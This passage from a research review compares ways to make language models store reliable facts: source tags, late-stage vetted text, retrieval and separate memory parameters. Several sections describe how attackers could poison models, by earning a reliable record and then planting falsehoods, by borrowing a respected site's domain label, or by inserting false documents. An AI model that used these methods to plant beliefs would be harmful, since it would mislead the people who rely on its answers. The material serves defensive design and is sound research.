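The researchers used how accurately a model recalled the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Even a fairly small model therefore has room for the foundational facts, provided that it learns them in training.

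### What junk text costs

Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, who each appeared less than once on average, too rarely for the model to learn about them.

The junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. At that extreme, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100,000 useful biographies instead of roughly 2 million. Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the loss to a factor of 3 when each fact appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times.

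The researchers also put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. This cut the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, or about a million biographies in the same example. At 300 appearances, the loss disappeared. They didn't tell the model that the token marked useful text. The researchers compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and expect that a model could learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge.

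"Junk" in this experiment meant rare information, not false information. When the junk repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The experiment therefore shows that large numbers of one-off details can crowd out useful facts and that a tag can protect those facts, but not that a tag helps a model choose between true and false statements. Losing some of the web's one-off details, such as a product's serial number, matters little, but others are the obscure facts that give web-trained models their wide coverage.

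### Source tags on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried tags on ordinary web text. For the first 90 percent of training, each page began with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the tags out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with labels on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. With labels, the score was 3.3 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but only 0.2 points higher on MMLU, and it was lower on three other tests. The team ran each experiment once, so some of these differences may be chance.

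Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. The model being trained could still have learned about reliability, because a random string still identifies the source. But short topic labels written by a model, such as "technology leader biography", gave almost the same score, so the labels may help only by grouping similar pages together.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) of the Swiss university EPFL got mixed results when they tested the idea on FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses as labels matched an unlabelled model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, the labelled model averaged 46.9 percent and the unlabelled one 46.7. They could not reproduce the benefit of the Gao team's method, possibly because they used different training text and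 testing software.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), compared more kinds of label. The table shows average scores on nine tests for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Label at the start of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Educational quality score, two digits | 47.3% |
| Educational quality score, one digit | 46.6% |
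| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7% |

Detailed labels helped a little, but coarse ones did not. This suggests that the simplest version of the idea, a single label for "vetted", may not help, although Allen-Zhu and Li's single token worked well on their artificial text. Combining the web address with the quality score gave no lasting improvement over using either alone.

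Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling short prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on sentences from artificial grammars, some with labels showing which grammar rules had produced each sentence. They then had the models complete new sentences without labels. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without labels wrote a grammatical sentence 81 percent of the time, and one trained with the fullest labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded a little over 80 percent of the time. The labelled model had relied on its labels and was worse at working out the grammar from a few words. Questions about basic facts are often short, so they could be affected, but the EPFL tests showed no such damage in models trained on real text.

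These studies measured general ability. They did not test which source a model follows when a reliable one and an unreliable one disagree about a fact, which is what a developer would most want to know.

### Learning from a source's record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) compared sources, though with artificial text. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

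In the first stage, random strings replaced the names of famous people. Some training lines linked a string to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and others were questions and answers about the string. Every linking line carried one of two random tags, one used only for correct links and the other only for wrong ones. If the link from "xyz" to Cleopatra had the first tag, the answers about "xyz" fitted her. A line with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers about "abc" described someone who had lived in Britain.

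In the second stage, the model trained on links between new strings and new people, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage except the tags indicated which links were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their links had carried the tag with the better record.

The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant". In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew in larger models. It also appeared in Llama 2. The researchers suspect that the first stage changes the model so that learning a line with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions, but their evidence is incomplete.

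One result does not fit the others. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on links with a tag it had not seen before than on links with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. If the same thing happened on the web, a brand-new site might influence a model more than an established encyclopedia.

### Whether an attacker could look reliable

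The model in this experiment learned which tag to trust from how well its links agreed with the rest of the training text. On the web, learning this way would favor the majority view. If most pages about a subject repeat a myth, a site that repeats it will seem more reliable than one that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way.

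An attacker could also build a good record and then exploit it. In one variation, text with the reliable tag was correct for 95 percent of the people, and text with the unreliable tag was wrong for 95 percent. The model learned the few false links under the reliable tag more strongly than the few true ones under the unreliable tag. A website that was accurate about everything except one company or one war would have a similar record.

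An attacker might find it even easier to use someone else's reputation. A domain label covers the whole page, so the attacker's text would carry a respected site's name whether they posted it as a comment, edited it into Wikipedia, or published it on a domain that a publisher had let lapse.

A name that merely sounds trustworthy may have an effect too. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, their model scored 60.9 percent, versus 53.6 percent with the address of the forum 4chan. An address they invented, factquizmaster.com, also improved the answers. They added these addresses when the model was answering questions, so the results do not show that it would learn more from an invented site during training.

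Signs of authority within the text seem to matter less. Slocum and colleagues found that naming famous institutions made no difference to a planted belief, while replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened it somewhat. An attacker can easily produce technical language with a language model. The experiments also suggest that labeling false documents is not enough to stop a model from using their claims elsewhere. Every false document began with the same unusual marker, which the ordinary web pages in the mix lacked, yet the model still used the false claims in its everyday answers. However, nothing in its training had connected the marker with falsehood, so a marker that the model had learned to associate with false claims might work better.

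### Vetted text near the end of training

Many developers change the mix of text in the last part of pretraining. By then, each update changes the model less, and little text remains to overwrite what it learns. This last part can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues used labels throughout training, their model averaged 50.3 percent on tests without labels. Leaving the labels out of the final tenth of training raised the average to 56.7 percent.

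Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested the best-documented recent method for using vetted text. They added rewritten Wikipedia articles to a late stage of Olmo 3's training and gained one to three points. The added text came to 5 billion tokens, which made up 5 percent of that stage but would be less than 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's main mix.

The experiment included no run with the same articles spread through all of pretraining, so it did not separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the text. Giving articles more weight late in training may also do little for the best-known facts, since even a larger amount of Wikipedia text barely helped with popular subjects in the team's other tests.

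Late training also concentrates falsehoods. A planted text makes up about 60 times as large a share of a 100-billion-token stage as of the main mix, so developers have more reason to check late-stage text than any other. There is also less of it to check. At the reading speed used earlier, one person would need about 125 working years to read 5 billion tokens, compared with 150,000 for the main mix. If an error turned up later, a developer who had saved a copy of the model from before the last stage could correct the text and repeat only that stage, using about a sixtieth of the computing power needed to train on the main mix.

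### Looking facts up in documents

Developers can go further and leave the facts in documents. With retrieval, software searches a collection for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model can learn language and everyday knowledge from the whole web, then look up facts such as the boiling point of water in a reference work.

Pouransari and colleagues compared two collections, using models trained on the web text of DCLM-Baseline. The table shows average scores on seven tests that require specific knowledge. The last row shows the team's design, which stores facts in separate parameters.

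| Source of extra facts | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 38.5% | 46.9% |
| Documents from DCLM-Baseline | 32.6% | 38.1% | 46.1% |
| Documents from English Wikipedia | 35.0% | 41.6% | 49.2% |
| Separate parameters | 38.4% | 44.5% | 52.4% |

Searching 21 gigabytes of Wikipedia raised the scores at every model size, while searching 70 terabytes of web pages slightly lowered them. Web text that is good for training can evidently be poor for looking things up. The models had also trained on those web pages, so they may have had little to gain from reading them again. The comparison probably understates the value of retrieval in a finished chatbot, because these small models weren't trained to use documents. On tests of more common knowledge, Wikipedia passages slightly lowered the scores.

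Retrieval makes correction easy because an editor can change a page and the model can use the new version in its next answer without retraining. But the model may ignore the new version and repeat what it learned in training, as many did with well-known capitals in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests. This protects a famous fact against a poisoned document, but it can also leave the model giving an outdated answer when the fact has changed, as it did when Kazakhstan renamed its capital.

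Protection against poisoning depends on what the software searches. A small vetted collection can have the same safeguards as a small vetted training corpus, such as a delay before new edits take effect. If the software searches the open web, the model has to judge the sources itself, and current evidence suggests that models do this poorly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt suggested an answer to an exam question and stated how reliable the source of that suggestion was. Even when the stated reliability was 0 percent, which implies that the suggestion is wrong, Gemma and Qwen models moved substantially towards it.

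*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) distinguishes misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement. The exam test seems to show the second failure, since the prompt stated the reliability outright. Asking a model to judge its sources first may therefore not be enough. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers, its score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

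Developers could instead train a model to accept whatever appears in a specially marked section of its prompt, and allow only vetted text there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows that, in one model, such training nearly erased an internal signal that distinguished false statements in that section from true ones. Before training, the signal measured 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. Afterwards, the figures were 0.013 and 0.010. The signal also weakened for false statements outside the marked section. Without it, an error that got into the vetted text might be harder to detect.

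### Storing facts in separate parameters

Pouransari and colleagues wanted to keep rare facts from overwriting one another. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and kept splitting in the same way. The main models used three levels, with 4,096 groups at the lowest. Each group has its own block of parameters, which trains only on that group's documents, while the main network trains on everything. When someone asks a question, the software finds the closest group at each level and adds those groups' blocks to the network.

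The largest version took 153 million parameters at a time from a bank of 21.1 billion and added them to a network of 1.4 billion, which increased the running time by less than 10 percent. In one comparison, the score on the seven knowledge tests rose from 49.7 to 54.9 percent. A network with the same extra training and a general-purpose block of the same size reached 51.3 percent, so choosing the right block accounted for 3.6 points of the gain.

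The team also added blocks to finished models without changing the original parameters. Google's Gemma 3 270M improved from 1.7 to 49.2 percent accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 96.6 percent both before and after. Separate parameters may therefore matter less for basic facts once a model is reasonably large and well trained.

The team's paper, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, suggests that developers could correct such a model by deleting or updating the block that holds an error, but it does not test this. In a related test with the 410-million-parameter network, the researchers blocked the one-sixteenth of the memory bank that best matched questions about atomic numbers, and accuracy fell from 70 to 20 percent. Facts on one subject therefore seem to be stored together. But each of the smallest groups covers about 780,000 documents on average,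 so deleting a block to remove one wrong date would also remove many true facts.

Sorting by topic does little against poisoning, because false pages about a country end up in the same group as true ones, in the same proportion. Sorting by source would let a developer drop everything learned from a discredited publisher. Pouransari and colleagues mention a system along these lines, FlexOlmo, which combines a publicly trained module with exchangeable modules trained on private data.

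### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with a vetted-only corpus, a SYNTH-style corpus of rewritten articles, and filtered web text without additions. Entries marked E rest mainly on experiments, most of them with small models, and those marked A rest mainly on argument.

| Design | Accuracy | Coverage | Poisoning | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted text only | Weak on facts it seldom repeats (E) | Narrow (E) | Keeps out planted comments, but not every bad edit or fraudulent paper (A) | Errors are easy to trace, but the model needs retraining (A) |
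| Rewritten vetted text | High on the topics it includes (E) | Poor on other topics (E) | One altered passage can spread to about a hundred texts (A) | As above, after rewriting the passage (A) |
| Filtered web text | Strong on general tests, which seldom count falsehoods (E) | Wide (E) | Filters let some planted comments through (E) | Errors are hard to trace, and the model needs retraining (A) |
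| Web text with source tags | Small gains on general tests (E) | Wide (A) | An attacker can earn or borrow a good label (A) | Little easier than for untagged web text (A) |
| Web text, with vetted text added late | Small gains, mainly on less familiar subjects (E) | Wide (A) | Late falsehoods meet less contradiction, but there is less text to check (A) | Only the last stage needs repeating (A) |
| Web-trained model with vetted documents | Moderate gains on specific knowledge (E) | Wide (A) | Reviewers can check a small collection, but falsehoods from pretraining remain (A) | An editor can change a document without retraining (A) |
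| Web text with separate parameters | Large gains on rare facts (E) | Wide (E) | Topic groups keep true and false pages together (A) | Developers can remove a block, but lose true facts with it (A) |
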